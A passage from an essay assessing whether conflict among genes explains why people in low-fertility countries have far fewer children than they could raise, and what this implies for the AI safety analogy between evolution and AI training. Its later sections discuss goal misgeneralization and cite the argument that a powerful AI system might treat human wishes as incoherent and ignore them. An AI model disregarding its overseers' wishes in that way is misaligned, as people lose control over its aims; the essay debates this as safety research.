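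The estimate assumes that the number of children is proportional to fitness, as it was in Uppsala. It also assumes that only one couple changes its behavior while everyone else behaves as they do now. If all couples had ten children, competition for homes and jobs would soon change what was possible.

It also leaves out help to relatives. As the introduction showed, people would have to help relatives a great deal to make up for having few children themselves. Siblings in the same countries also have small families, so such help cannot be common enough to change the average much.

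Some of the gap exists because infertility or the lack of a partner prevents people from having the children they want, but most of it comes from what people want. If everyone in a low-fertility country had 2.2 children, close to what many people there say they want, the gap would still be 63 percent if people could have six children and 78 percent if they could have ten.

### Was the gap small in ancestral conditions?

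Kaplan and colleagues argue that human reproduction once came much closer to maximizing fitness. Human ancestors lived by hunting and gathering for more than two million years, while farming began only about 10,000 years ago. Foragers could not save much, so their wealth was mainly the food they ate and the skills they learned.

Under those conditions, a woman's body could adjust her family size without her deciding to. Food shortage and frequent breastfeeding both delay the return of ovulation after a birth. She would therefore become fertile again sooner when food was plentiful and she could support another child, and later when it was scarce, which protected the child she was already nursing. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that this system turned extra food into extra descendants fairly reliably. Money does not have the same effect, because earning more does not make a woman ovulate more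 often.

The evidence for a small ancestral gap is indirect. Men's status correlates with reproductive success in foraging societies, as the theory predicts. The Dogon result shows that women without modern contraception can be within about 17 percent of the best family size, although the Dogon are farmers. The Ache data and the African surveys, however, suggest that women in such populations might have left more descendants by having more births. But healthy women may have both more births and more surviving children, so these comparisons could exaggerate how many more descendants an average woman could have left.

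People may have fallen modestly short of maximizing fitness long before the condom. Kaplan and Lancaster suggest that this began when people acquired wealth they could store and pass on. They report that men in herding societies appear to marry fewer wives than they could afford, in order to leave more livestock to each child. In early modern Europe, landowning families kept their estates together by sending some sons and daughters to monasteries and convents. Even so, rich families in those societies generally had more children than poor ones.

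The gap can also grow without a fall in the number of children who reach adulthood. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* examined about 2,000 Finnish mothers whose first births were between the 1880s and the 1970s. Births per mother fell sharply, but so did child mortality, and the number of children each mother raised to adulthood stayed fairly constant. The number she could have raised, however, increased. A Dogon woman with two surviving children had about half of the 4.1 she could expect at best. A woman in a rich country today with two children has a third of her possible number if she can raise six, and a fifth if she can raise ten.

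## Comparing the two by size, direction and timing

In low-fertility countries, people fall roughly 60 to 85 percent short of the fitness they could achieve. For conflict among genes to be the main cause, it would have to reduce fitness by about that much. Some genes would also have to gain from small families, or from something that leads to them. Because families were much larger a few generations ago, the effect would also need to have grown sharply since then.

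### Size

The table expresses both the forms of conflict and the fitness gap as the percentage of potential fitness an average person loses.

| Source of loss | Average loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leber's disease | About 0.006% | Measured frequency; guess that no male carrier has children |
| Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes | Up to 0.02% | Measured frequency; guess that no patient has children |
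| Robertsonian fusions | Up to 0.05% | Measured frequency; guess that carriers lose half of their children |
| New transposable-element insertions | About 0.1%, at most 5% | Measured rate; rough estimate of the harmful share |
| One sperm distorter that researchers have missed | Up to 0.8% | Modeled from the limits of the sperm data |
| Rare sex-ratio drivers | Near zero | Modeled |
| Arms race between matrigenes and patrigenes | 1.6% to 4.6% | Modeled with invented values, not human data |
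| Competition between chromosomes to enter the egg | Up to about 9% | Guessed |
| **Fitness gap in low-fertility countries** | **60% to 85%** | Measured family sizes; guessed maximum |

If every form of conflict did the most harm listed and the losses compounded, the total loss would be about 18 percent. Couples who could otherwise have raised six children would raise an average of 4.9. The Swedes whom Goodman and colleagues followed had an average of 1.7.

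Even 18 percent overstates what these losses contribute to the gap, which depends on what people's motives lead them to do in their actual circumstances. A lost embryo reduces the number of children a couple could have, but not the number they want. A couple who want two children will usually try again and still end up with two. Most of the losses in the table therefore barely change how many children couples have, except among those who run out of time or cannot conceive.

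The gap would be smaller than it looks if modern parents could not raise six children well. But an 18 percent loss would account for the whole gap in the Swedish data only if the best family size were about 2.1 children, and estimated fitness in those data kept rising well beyond that number.

A single distorter also could not have produced a gap of 60 percent or more in the environment where it spread, because under Scott and West's condition it can spread only if it reduces its carriers' number of offspring by no more than half.

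### Costs that suppression could hide

The strongest objection to the size comparison is that the table leaves out harms that are hard to detect, such as those from suppression itself, from an arms race that damages the body without changing the trait, or from a distorter that everyone carries.

The largest possible hidden loss of fitness is the death of early embryos. Hurst (2022) reports in *Selfish centromeres and the wastefulness of human reproduction* that about 30 to 60 percent of human embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes before they implant in the womb. Nearly all of these embryos die. If each death meant one fewer child, this loss alone could be as large as the low end of the fitness gap.

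Hurst attributes many of these deaths to selfish centromeres. A centromere on its way to a polar body would be lost anyway, because the polar body will die. If it detaches and moves to the egg instead, the egg receives both members of the chromosome pair, and the resulting embryo has an extra chromosome and dies. But the mother can then conceive again sooner, and her next egg has an even chance of containing a copy of the same centromere. Killing an embryo can thus help a centromere spread, as long as the mother can replace the embryo easily.

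Comparisons between species fit this idea. The share of embryos with an error in any given chromosome is close to zero in zebrafish and *Xenopus* frogs, whose mothers save nothing when an embryo dies. It is about 0.04 percent in chickens and zebra finches, and about 1 percent in humans, cows, pigs and outbred mice. Mammals save the most when an embryo dies early, because the mother would otherwise have fed it for months.

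The evidence is far from conclusive. Fruit flies also have a high error rate, although Hurst doubts that they can replace lost offspring nearly as easily as mammals can. Mammalian eggs pause partway through meiosis, which might cause errors even without a selfish centromere.

The hypothesis also implies that the net loss of fitness is small, because the centromere can spread only if lost embryos are easily replaced. At the top of Hurst's range, there are 1.5 abnormal embryos for every normal one. If each delayed the next birth by two months, births that would have come 30 months apart would come 33 months apart, and the mother would have about 9 percent fewer children, which is the figure in the table. The earlier estimate of 6 percent was lower because it assumed one lost embryo per birth. The true delay is probably shorter, because most of these embryos die before the woman knows she is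 pregnant.

Hutterite birth rates set a more general limit on how much hidden genetic conflict could reduce fertility. Hutterite women carried whatever hidden conflicts the human genome contains, yet those who married gave birth about ten times on average. People without any genetic conflict might have even more children, but conflict that still allows ten births cannot explain why other couples have only one or two.

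### Who gains from a forgone child

Suppose that a person who could raise another child decides not to, and that none of their relatives benefits. The next table shows how many copies of a gene are lost on average as a result. It leaves out copies that would not be passed on further, such as the mitochondrial genes a son inherits from his mother.

| Gene in the person who forgoes the child | If the child would have been a daughter | If the child would have been a son | Average |
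|---|---|---|---|
| Autosomal gene, either sex | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| X-linked gene in a woman | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| X-linked gene in a man | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| Y-linked gene in a man | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| Mitochondrial gene in a woman | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| Mitochondrial gene in a man | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a person forgoes a child, no gene gains, and all but one kind lose the same amount. An autosomal gene loses the same amount whether it is a matrigene or a patrigene, because both have an even chance of reaching the child. The losses to genes on a man's X and Y chromosomes would differ only if he could choose the sex of the child he forgoes.

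A meiotic driver loses more than an ordinary gene when its carrier has fewer offspring. If the driver reaches 90 percent of the offspring, as the t haplotype does in male mice, it loses an average of 0.9 copies for each offspring forgone. The rival copy also loses, but only 0.1 copies on average.

A man's mitochondrial genes are the one exception, because he does not pass them on. A mitochondrial mutation that made men uninterested in fatherhood could persist if it did women no harm, but unless it benefited relatives, it could become common only by chance. Meanwhile, selection on men's other genes would favor any change that counteracted it. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, all of which help the cell release energy or make the proteins it needs to do so. Such a mutation would also not explain why women want small families, since a woman's mitochondrial genes lose as much as her other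 genes when she forgoes a child.

### When relatives benefit

A person's genes can have different interests if the person's decision helps relatives. Suppose someone has one fewer child in order to help a full sister or full brother. The table shows how many extra children the sibling must raise for each kind of gene to break even.

| Gene in the helper | Helping a full sister | Helping a full brother |
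|---|---|---|
| Autosomal gene | 2 | 2 |
| Woman's X-linked gene from her mother | 2 | 2 |
| Woman's X-linked gene from her father | 1 | Never |
| Man's X-linked gene | 2 | 2 |
| Man's Y-linked gene | Never | 1 |
| Woman's mitochondrial gene | 1 | Never |
| Man's mitochondrial gene | Gains from any help | No effect |

The thresholds follow from who shares which genes. A father has only one X chromosome, so all his daughters inherit the same one. A woman's full sister therefore always shares her paternal X-linked genes, but her brother cannot, because he received a Y from their father. Full sisters also share their mitochondrial genes.

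For example, a woman has two fewer children than she could, and her sister raises three more as a result. The woman's mitochondrial genes and the genes on her paternal X chromosome each gain half a copy on average, but her autosomal genes each lose a quarter of a copy. If her sister had raised five more children instead of three, all of these genes would have gained.

Autosomal matrigenes and patrigenes agree in both cases, because full siblings are equally related through both parents. They diverge when the relative belongs to only one side of the family, such as a half-sibling or a first cousin on the mother's side. If a woman has one fewer child in order to help this cousin, her autosomal matrigenes gain if the cousin raises more than four extra children, while her patrigenes never gain. An autosomal gene that acts the same whichever parent it came from gains only if the cousin raises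 more than eight. Selection can act on the difference only through imprinted genes, which are less than 1 percent of the total.

Even the lowest of these thresholds is hard for the couple with one child to meet. If the woman has five fewer children than she could have, her sister must raise five extra children to make up the loss to the woman's mitochondrial genes.

Menopause is the case where theory most directly predicts that some genes gain from lower fertility. In the model from the introduction, genes from a woman's father benefit if her fertility ends earlier, because of the effect on relatives around her. But women in rich countries often have their last child in their early thirties, more than a decade before menopause, so moving menopause by a year or two would rarely change how many children they have.

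### Small families as a side effect

A gene can reduce fertility without gaining from the reduction. Conflict might shape some other drive, such as appetite or an infant's attachment to its mother, and reduce family size as a side effect. Night waking is possibly an example. If patrigenes made infants wake more often, exhausted parents with access to contraception might stop after one child, even though selection had favored the waking for a different reason.

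This is a better argument than the claim that some genes gain directly from small families, and the calculation of gene copies does not rule it out. But suppose an allele raises an infant's chance of survival by 5 percent and later reduces the number of children it has as an adult by 5 percent. Carriers then leave slightly fewer descendants than other people (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975), so the allele does not spread. The side effect must therefore be smaller than the benefit, at least in the environment where the allele spreads.

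There is also no obvious reason why such side effects should all reduce fertility. Conflict over one drive might make people want more children, while conflict over another might make them want fewer. The effects would produce a large gap only if they were mostly in one direction, or if a few harmful ones had become much stronger in modern conditions.

### Timing

Fertility has fallen much faster than the genome can change. In most of Europe, it dropped from more than five children per mother to fewer than three between the late nineteenth century and about 1970, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. Some countries changed faster. South Korea's fertility rate fell 88 percent in roughly two generations, from about six children per woman in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023.

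The Uppsala records show part of the decline within families. The cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average. Members of the cohort who became parents had 2.3, a drop of more than a quarter in one generation. The comparison leaves out childless members of the cohort, because everyone in the earlier generation was a parent. It is still approximate, because large families had more chances to appear in the hospital's birth records.

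Even a distorter inherited by every child of a carrier would spread too slowly to explain the worldwide decline in fertility. If it did no harm and began as one in 10,000 copies of its gene, about 12 generations, or 300 years, would pass before most people carried it. If it reduced its carriers' fertility, it would spread even more slowly. To explain the decline, similar distorters would also have had to arise in Sweden, South Korea and many other places at nearly the same time.

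Ordinary selection works in the opposite direction because alleles that lead to small families become rarer, as the Icelandic study of education illustrates. Recent genetic change should therefore have raised fertility slightly.

So a conflict that had the same effect on every generation cannot explain the fall, though it might explain a shortfall that was already there. Suppose conflict has always reduced the number of children everyone could have by about 17 percent, the upper end of the shortfall for most Dogon women. It would reduce six possible children to five, and something else would have to explain the drop from five to the Uppsala cohort's 1.7.

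### An old conflict in a new environment

However, a gene's effect can change with the environment even if the gene stays the same. An allele that makes people eat whenever they can may do little harm where food is scarce and cause obesity where it is plentiful. Similarly, a conflict between genes that once moved a motive slightly away from the individual optimum might have a large effect on people who have contraception, long schooling and paid work.

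Timing alone cannot refute this reply, because every evolutionary explanation of the decline combines old genes with a new environment. But accepting the reply means giving up much of the original claim, because the changed environment would then produce most of the gap, as it does in the outdated-motives account. Conflict would add to that explanation only if the genes involved in it responded to modern conditions differently from other genes.

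Researchers could test this with DNA and family records that cover the fall in fertility. The clearest support would be alleles that reduce the number of children only when inherited from a particular parent, and that have a stronger effect in people born after the decline than in those born before it. The Icelandic data are promising because they combine genealogies with DNA from people born between 1910 and 1990. A change over time alone would not be enough, because an ordinary allele for patience or ambition might also begin to reduce fertility when universities and contraceptives became available.

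A second test would compare groups of genes. If conflict matters, genes in imprinted regions and on the X chromosome should account for more of the variation in family size than equally large groups of other genes active in the brain. Mitochondrial variants should reduce family size more in men than in women, because selection removes only those that harm women.

Neither test would detect an allele that everyone has. To find one, researchers could study people who have a broken copy of an imprinted gene but are healthy enough to raise a family. If losing the active copy made them want noticeably more children than their siblings do, the normal gene would be a plausible cause of small families. Researchers would still have to show that conflict had shaped that gene. No study has reported any of these results.

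### Rival explanations

**Motives that once tracked fitness.** John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued that evolved emotions reflect conditions that recurred over many past generations, so they can lead to behavior that does not increase fitness today. Donald Symons also argued that selection produced specific desires, such as for food, sex and status, and not a general desire to reproduce as much as possible. This explanation passes the tests of direction and timing, because nearly all of a person's genes can lose together, and the loss can appear as soon as the environment changes. But the simplest version, in which modern contraception separated sex from reproduction, is incomplete. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* points out that withdrawal was critical in many fertility declines, and that all populations have probably tried to control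 their reproduction in some way. So people must also have had reasons to want fewer children. Kaplan and colleagues suggest one, an evolved tendency to invest in children's skills, which now leads parents to spend a great deal on each child. The review also notes that hardly anyone has built formal models of fertility decline based on outdated motives, so the idea has yielded few precise, testable predictions.

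**Norms of small families.** Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd argue that people tend to copy those with high status, a habit that is useful on average but can spread behavior that reduces fitness. Someone who postpones having children to become a teacher or a manager may have fewer descendants but influence many more people. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model in which a preference for small families spreads even against strong natural selection, provided that people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. Field evidence also supports this explanation. *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* compared 22 communities in Poland and found that less educated women had fewer children than expected if their neighbors were well educated. The average education of the community had a larger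 effect than a woman's own. Norms can change within a generation, so this explanation fits the timing well. It explains less about how the decline began, because most of the models assume from the start that high-status people have small families. Neighbors also share schools, jobs and housing costs, which makes it hard to separate imitation from similar responses to the same conditions.

**Limits on what genes can specify.** In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculates that a full list of the connections in a human brain would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, which is too small by a factor of roughly 600,000. Genes must therefore rely on general rules for growing and adjusting a brain. They can make sugar taste good, but each person has to learn an idea such as "number of descendants", and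 it is hard to see how genes could attach a desire to it in advance. Alex Turner made this argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). It helps to explain why people do not pursue fitness as such, but it cannot explain the whole gap, because genes would not have to specify anything so abstract to make people have more children. A stronger desire to hold and care for a baby of one's own would have much of that effect, and many people already have that desire to some degree. There may have been little selection to strengthen it while sex led to pregnancy anyway and breastfeeding and the food supply spaced the births.

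## Whether fitness is one objective that selection could have instilled

The objection in the introduction claimed that conflict among a couple's genes explains why they have one child, and that those genes never shared a single objective. Comparing magnitudes answers only the first claim, because the conflict may be too weak to explain the couple's family size even if the genes had no shared objective. If they had none, human motives could not have departed from it, and AI safety researchers would have to describe their standard example differently.

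The question is difficult partly because "fitness" has two meanings. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* distinguishes fitness as a measurable quantity, which describes how traits spread, from fitness as a goal, which explains why the parts of an organism work together. Fitness can be measured wherever individuals differ in how much they reproduce, but a further argument is needed to show that organisms look as if designed to maximize it.

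### The case for a maximand

The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to supply that argument mathematically, using a device from economics called an optimization program. Gardner and Grafen (2009) explain in *Capturing the superorganism* that it consists of a strategy, the set of all possible strategies, and a function that gives each one a score, called the maximand. Such a program defines a goal without implying that anyone reaches it.

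The other half of the argument is an equation by the geneticist George Price. When selection is the only force at work, the change in an allele's frequency over one generation is

Δp = Cov(w, p)

where w is an individual's number of offspring relative to the average, and p is, in the simplest case, 1 for individuals with the allele and 0 for the rest. The covariance is positive when individuals with the allele tend to have more offspring.

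Grafen found six links between the program and the equation, which Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, list in plain words. Imagine birds that raise an average of 2.0 chicks if they lay three eggs, 2.4 if they lay four and 2.1 if they lay five, and suppose that chicks simply inherit their mother's clutch size. For these birds, the six links amount to the following:

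- If every bird lays four eggs, no allele changes in frequency, and no rare variant can spread.
- If every bird lays three, no allele changes in frequency, but a rare allele for laying four would spread.
- If half lay three and half lay four, the allele for four rises from 50 to 54.5 percent in one generation, as Price's equation predicts.
- If no allele is changing in frequency and no variant could spread, every bird must already be laying four.

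Gardner and Grafen report that all six links hold for individuals whose maximand is inclusive fitness. They then test whether a group can have a maximand too. All six links hold if the group's members are genetically identical. Four hold if the members differ genetically but something completely prevents them from competing, and none hold if they compete freely.

Twyman and Gardner extend this to insect colonies in which a queen reproduces and her workers do not. All six links still hold, as long as any workers that influence the colony's traits are related to the queen. The queen and workers need not be genetically identical, because selection cannot act within a colony that has only one breeder.

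A body is like a group whose members are genes, and fair meiosis prevents most of those genes from competing. But Gardner and Grafen leave meiotic drive out of their model to consider the case most favorable to adaptation. Their theorems therefore cannot show that the genes in a real body share an objective, so that requires other evidence, such as the suppression of selfish elements. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, likewise write that treating the individual as the unit of design has worked partly because selection tends to push different genes in the same direction and the rest of the genome, the "parliament of genes", tends to suppress selfish ones.

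### Which quantity, and how nearly maximized

Hamilton's inclusive fitness also requires the effects of social behavior to be additive. Suppose one hunter alone brings home enough food to raise one extra child, and two hunters together bring enough for five. Three of the five children depend on both hunters, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Levin and Grafen concede that nobody has shown that organisms maximize inclusive fitness in a fully general model, but they defend the idea as an approximation. In a population near its optimum, heritable differences in behavior are small, so two relatives will seldom both depart from normal behavior at the same time, and the credit they would have to share hardly matters.

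Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, propose a different maximand. They imagine a "reference gene" that is rare, passes fairly to offspring and is almost never active. Such a gene gains only when the body as a whole is good at passing on genes, so it represents what they call the genome's "majority interest". The number of its copies that exist because of one organism is

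s × Σ r Δn

where s is the chance of passing the gene to a given child (one-half in humans), Δn is the number of offspring that a class of relatives has because the organism exists, and r is relatedness to that class. The organism's own offspring count in full, with r equal to 1.

Fromhage and Jennions conclude that organisms should maximize the sum Σ r Δn. They call it "folk" inclusive fitness because textbooks often mistake it for Hamilton's definition. Unlike the folk version, Hamilton's definition subtracts the offspring that an individual owes to others. Suppose a woman raises three children, one of them only because her sister gave her an unusual amount of help, and she enables her sister to raise two more. Her inclusive fitness is 2 + (2 × ½) = 3 by Hamilton's definition and 3 + (2 × ½) = 4 by the folk one.

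Their case against Hamilton's version includes the example of a species in which animals breed in pairs and one member can raise two young only if the other helps. If we subtract every offspring that depends on help, the breeder's inclusive fitness is zero, while the helper gets credit for a relative's young. Helping would then always beat breeding, which is absurd.

Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that this misreads Hamilton. The subtraction removes only help that departs from the population's average. If the two animals are full siblings, a breeder that became a helper would lose two offspring of its own and gain two weighted at one-half each, for a net loss of one, so breeding is better.

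Wild and West also set two tests for any maximand: the organism must control it, and selection must favor genes that increase it. They argue that folk inclusive fitness fails both. The woman does not control how much her sister helps her, and the folk version counts help both when people give it and when they receive it. If an allele led people to have two fewer children so that their full siblings could have three more, the folk total would rise, but the allele would become rarer. Fromhage and Jennions anticipated the double counting. They propose comparing an individual's total with what it would have been if that individual alone had behaved differently. Wild and West answer that when this gives correct predictions, two errors have canceled out, and that ordinary inclusive fitness gives the same predictions.

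The dispute makes no difference for the couple with one child. If each partner forgoes five children and no relative benefits as a result, each partner's fitness falls by five under both versions.

Other doubts concern how close organisms come to maximizing anything. According to Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, population geneticists have distrusted maximization arguments ever since P. A. P. Moran showed that average fitness can fall even in a model without chance events. Explicit maximization results depend on additional assumptions about genetics, according to *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in Grafen's project. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts assuming optimality as a research method but doubts that selection reliably produces optimal outcomes, because the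 result depends on chance, genetic details and the stability of the environment.

Fromhage and Jennions accept part of this. Their maximand ranks the options open to an organism in its present surroundings, and it need not increase over time, because the surroundings change. This allows for a wide fitness gap. If living conditions change faster than genes can, people may be far from the maximum even though selection is still pushing them toward it.

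### The organism as arbiter

Haig agrees that biologists can treat an organism as an optimizer when the same traits would best help all its genes spread. When different traits would favor different genes, Grafen identifies the individual's interest with that of the largest set of genes that spread under the same conditions. Haig objects that imprinting and recombination split this set into groups with different interests, and that in some dealings with relatives no group has a majority. He proposes treating the organism as an arbiter among these interests, so that its traits can be adaptations without being optimal.

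One example of the difference is the man who could have one fewer child so that his maternal half-sister could have three more. His matrigenes would gain, while his patrigenes and his unimprinted genes, which act the same from either parent, would lose. If the unimprinted majority defines his interest, he should not help her. On Haig's view, what he does depends on how the conflict among his genes is resolved, and the result need not maximize anything.

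This is a serious challenge to a single objective in the treatment of relatives. Ågren and Patten likewise note that treating an organism as an agent assumes that its parts work toward the same goal, which genetic conflict threatens. But an arbiter is needed only when the genes' interests differ. When people forgo a child and no relative benefits, their autosomal matrigenes and patrigenes lose equally, so one child is too few for either set of genes.

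### Genes in the AI safety argument

The AI safety writers who use the human example did not overlook selfish genes. In *Evolving to Extinction* (2007), Yudkowsky describes natural selection as a competition among alleles for frequency in the gene pool, and calls the contest between two alleles at the same locus "a zero-sum game". His example is a distorter on the male sex chromosome of some mice. A carrier with four offspring has four sons, all with the distorter, whereas an ordinary male has two sons with his Y chromosome. The distorter therefore spreads twice as fast as its rival, even as females become so scarce that the population may die out. (The best-studied driver in house mice, the t haplotype, is on chromosome 17, but the reasoning does not depend on the species.)

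The example makes it harder to describe selection as having a single criterion, as Yudkowsky did in *Thou Art Godshatter*. The distorter succeeds as an allele while harming most of the other genes in the mouse. "Inclusive fitness" in the AI safety argument can therefore mean either the success of an allele or the success of the whole organism. The two nearly coincide for an ordinary gene with fair transmission but diverge for a driver like the distorter.

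In his 2022 essay, Soares grants that evolution cannot want anything, and that nobody can say whether it "wanted" people to have many descendants or many copies of their genomes. But he argues that people would not have cared even if evolution had made a clear request, and that a powerful AI system might likewise conclude that human wishes are too incoherent to count as goals and ignore them.

This is a good reply to anyone who finds the absence of a clear goal reassuring, but it does less to defend the original comparison. If selection had no definite objective, humans are not an example of a definite objective that failed to take hold, though they might be an example of what happens when the objective is vague. That is a different argument, but it could still be relevant to AI because people also find it hard to specify what they want from a machine.

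### What past selection leaves undecided

Soares also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children became digital and no longer had genomes. He expects they would not, and takes this as evidence that people care about something other than genetic fitness. Alex Turner replied in a comment on the essay that the history of selection does not determine what the objective was. In the ancestral past, spreading one's genome always went together with spreading the information that makes up oneself, so any record of which ancestors succeeded fits both objectives. Having digital children would count as a failure to spread one's genome, but it might still count as spreading the information that makes up oneself.

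*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that selection rewards traits that new individuals inherit, not the sheer number of DNA copies. If the number of copies were what mattered, cells could gain by making several extra copies of their whole genome, which would take few resources, but they do not. The essay concludes that parents who want some of their traits to live on already want much of what counts as genetic success. A footnote concedes that transposable elements and viruses fall somewhere in between. Transposable elements do spread by multiplying DNA, so part of the genome gains from what the essay says selection does not reward.

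Turner's argument is sound, but it applies only where the candidate objectives favor different choices, as they do for digital children. A couple who decide against a second child will pass on fewer genomes, fewer traits and less of the information that makes them up, so the objectives agree in that case. Past selection could have settled this case even if it left many other questions about the objective open.

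Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI safety, argues that fitness was never the target of selection and only measures how strong selection was. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light color. The breeder starts with 120 copies of an allele for lightness and 80 of one for darkness, and lets all the lightest moths breed but only some of the others. On average, each light allele leaves 45 copies and each dark allele 32.5. The breeder wanted light moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. The fitness figures measure how strongly the breeding favored light moths.

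Sotala adds that in nature, the traits that selection favors keep changing. Light peppered moths did best in England before industrial soot darkened the trees, dark ones did best afterwards, and light ones did best again once the air was cleaner. By the same reasoning, selection favored particular human traits, such as caring for one's children and sexual jealousy, and people still have them. He also notes that people limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide, so a desire for children always had to compete with other desires.

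Unlike nature, however, the moth breeder has a purpose apart from the moths' reproduction. Natural selection favored light moths and later dark ones for the same reason, which is that each color helped moths survive and reproduce at the time. Biologists can also use fitness to make predictions, which they could not do if it only recorded which traits had won. Levin and Grafen point out that inclusive fitness lets biologists predict how many eggs a bird should lay, or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, and then check.

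Sotala is right that selection favored whichever motives led to descendants in the conditions of the time, whether or not those motives aimed at fitness. But Yudkowsky explained people's many separate desires in much the same way. Sotala's point changes how we describe what happened more than what we should expect when conditions change.

### Relative share or total numbers

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell draws the opposite lesson from human history. He measures success by the number of gene copies and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He argues that failure would have left evidence, such as the ruins of intelligent species that died out because greater intelligence led them to stop reproducing. He concedes that nobody would be here to notice if such failures were too common, but says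 that people could still have found the remains of earlier ones.

Critics replied in the comments that selection promotes alleles that increase their relative frequency, not their total number. Cannell objected that gene drives, which spread through biased inheritance, would then count as great successes, as would an allele that reached every member of a species while cutting its population from a million to ten. One critic accepted this implication because evolution is not directed toward avoiding extinction.

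The commenter TekhneMakre offered a test case with two genes. Gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring than non-carriers, but each copy slightly reduces everyone's reproduction. Gene B does the reverse. The table adds invented numbers for asexual organisms that each have one surviving offspring before either gene appears.

| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers' offspring compared with non-carriers' | 5% more | 5% fewer |
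| Effect on everyone if all carry the gene | 20% fewer offspring | 20% more offspring |
| Average offspring if all carry the gene | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| What selection does | Spreads it | Eliminates it |

Gene A would rise from 1 to 99 percent of the population in about 190 generations. The population would then shrink by 16 percent per generation if nothing else changed. Gene B would make the population grow, but it would disappear. Cannell answered that gene A might fail in the long run, because selection among larger groups favors those that suppress such genes. TekhneMakre replied that selection within a gene pool is far stronger, and that Cannell was choosing the goal after seeing the outcome.

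TekhneMakre is right about which quantity explains how traits evolve. Total numbers are also a poor measure of whether people's motives track their fitness, since a population can grow because fewer children die, even while each couple has fewer children than it could raise. Cannell's measure is more useful to someone who fears that a powerful AI system will wipe out humanity, because that concern is about the whole species, and so far human motives have not led to extinction.

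*The Evolution Argument Sucks* speculates that a moderate desire for children left people free to do other things, including building the industrial civilization that allowed the population to grow so large. But an allele that gave its carriers fewer children while benefiting everyone would be like gene B in the two-gene example, and selection would remove it. The suggestion could work only if carriers or their relatives received enough of the benefit themselves. A commenter on the essay added that the number of babies people have is easy to measure, unlike their contribution to industrialization, and is far above chance and far below the optimum.

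Relative frequency and total numbers would diverge even if there were no conflict within any genome. Gene A is passed on at the normal Mendelian odds, and its carriers' extra offspring also inherit copies of the carriers' other genes.

### How evolution differs from AI training

Some critics reject the comparison between evolution and AI training whatever selection's objective was. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI systems, adjusts all of a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. In their view, evolution is like designing a learning procedure and then letting it run, so we should not be surprised that the results are hard to predict.

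They think learning within a lifetime is a closer parallel. Most children who grow up in a culture where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will come to think so too, and in that case "you do get what you train for". *The Evolution Argument Sucks* agrees that evolution produces a general design and not an individual trained brain. A genome may be unable to specify an abstract goal that every adult will hold in every environment, but that would be little evidence about whether developers can train such a goal into a particular network.

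This is a strong objection to treating the human case as a forecast. It fits Zador's calculation that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, and it gives a reason for the fitness gap that may not apply to AI systems. But it does not show that direct training produces the intended goal. A commenter on the same essay restates the worry without mentioning evolution, arguing that when a process adjusts a complicated system until it scores well, one cannot tell from the score how the system achieves it, so its behavior in new situations is hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues' example also involves children who stay in the culture that taught them, whereas the AI safety argument is about what happens after circumstances change.

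### Which objections depend on the size of conflict

Critics who claim that humans did not really fail to learn evolution's objective often combine three objections, only one of which becomes much weaker if genetic conflict is small.

| Objection | Does it depend on how large the conflict is? |
|---|---|
| A person's genes disagree | Yes. If their best family sizes are five and six, they still agree that one is too few |
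| The objective is underdefined | Very little. Genomes or information, and relative or total numbers, are open questions even without conflict |
| Evolution differs from AI training | No. Selection would act only on the genome even if all genes had identical interests |

The argument from disagreement fails for family size because the conflicts that researchers have measured or modeled are much too small. It still has some force for behavior toward half-siblings and cousins, where one set of genes can gain while another loses. One could reasonably argue that people have no single evolved standard for treating their relatives.

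A small conflict therefore supports a limited conclusion about AI. Other things being equal, selection pushed nearly all human genes toward having more children, yet it produced people who often choose to have few. The human case is thus a real example of a process that consistently rewarded one result and produced minds that want other things. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this much but disputes arguments that go further.

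We cannot infer from the size of intragenomic conflict how often AI training will have a similar result, or how far a system's goals will depart from the intended ones. Humans are a single case, and selection shaped them through a genome that could specify only a limited amount. A large conflict would have made humans a poor example of training toward one objective, but possibly a better example of training toward several conflicting objectives, so it would not have been a reason for optimism about AI.

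*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the appeal to evolution with estimating the casualties of an ongoing war from the average of past wars. That estimate might be reasonable before the war starts, but any decent count from the war itself should replace it. Researchers can now train AI systems toward known objectives and observe what they do in unfamiliar situations, and the results are much better evidence about AI than the number of children people have.
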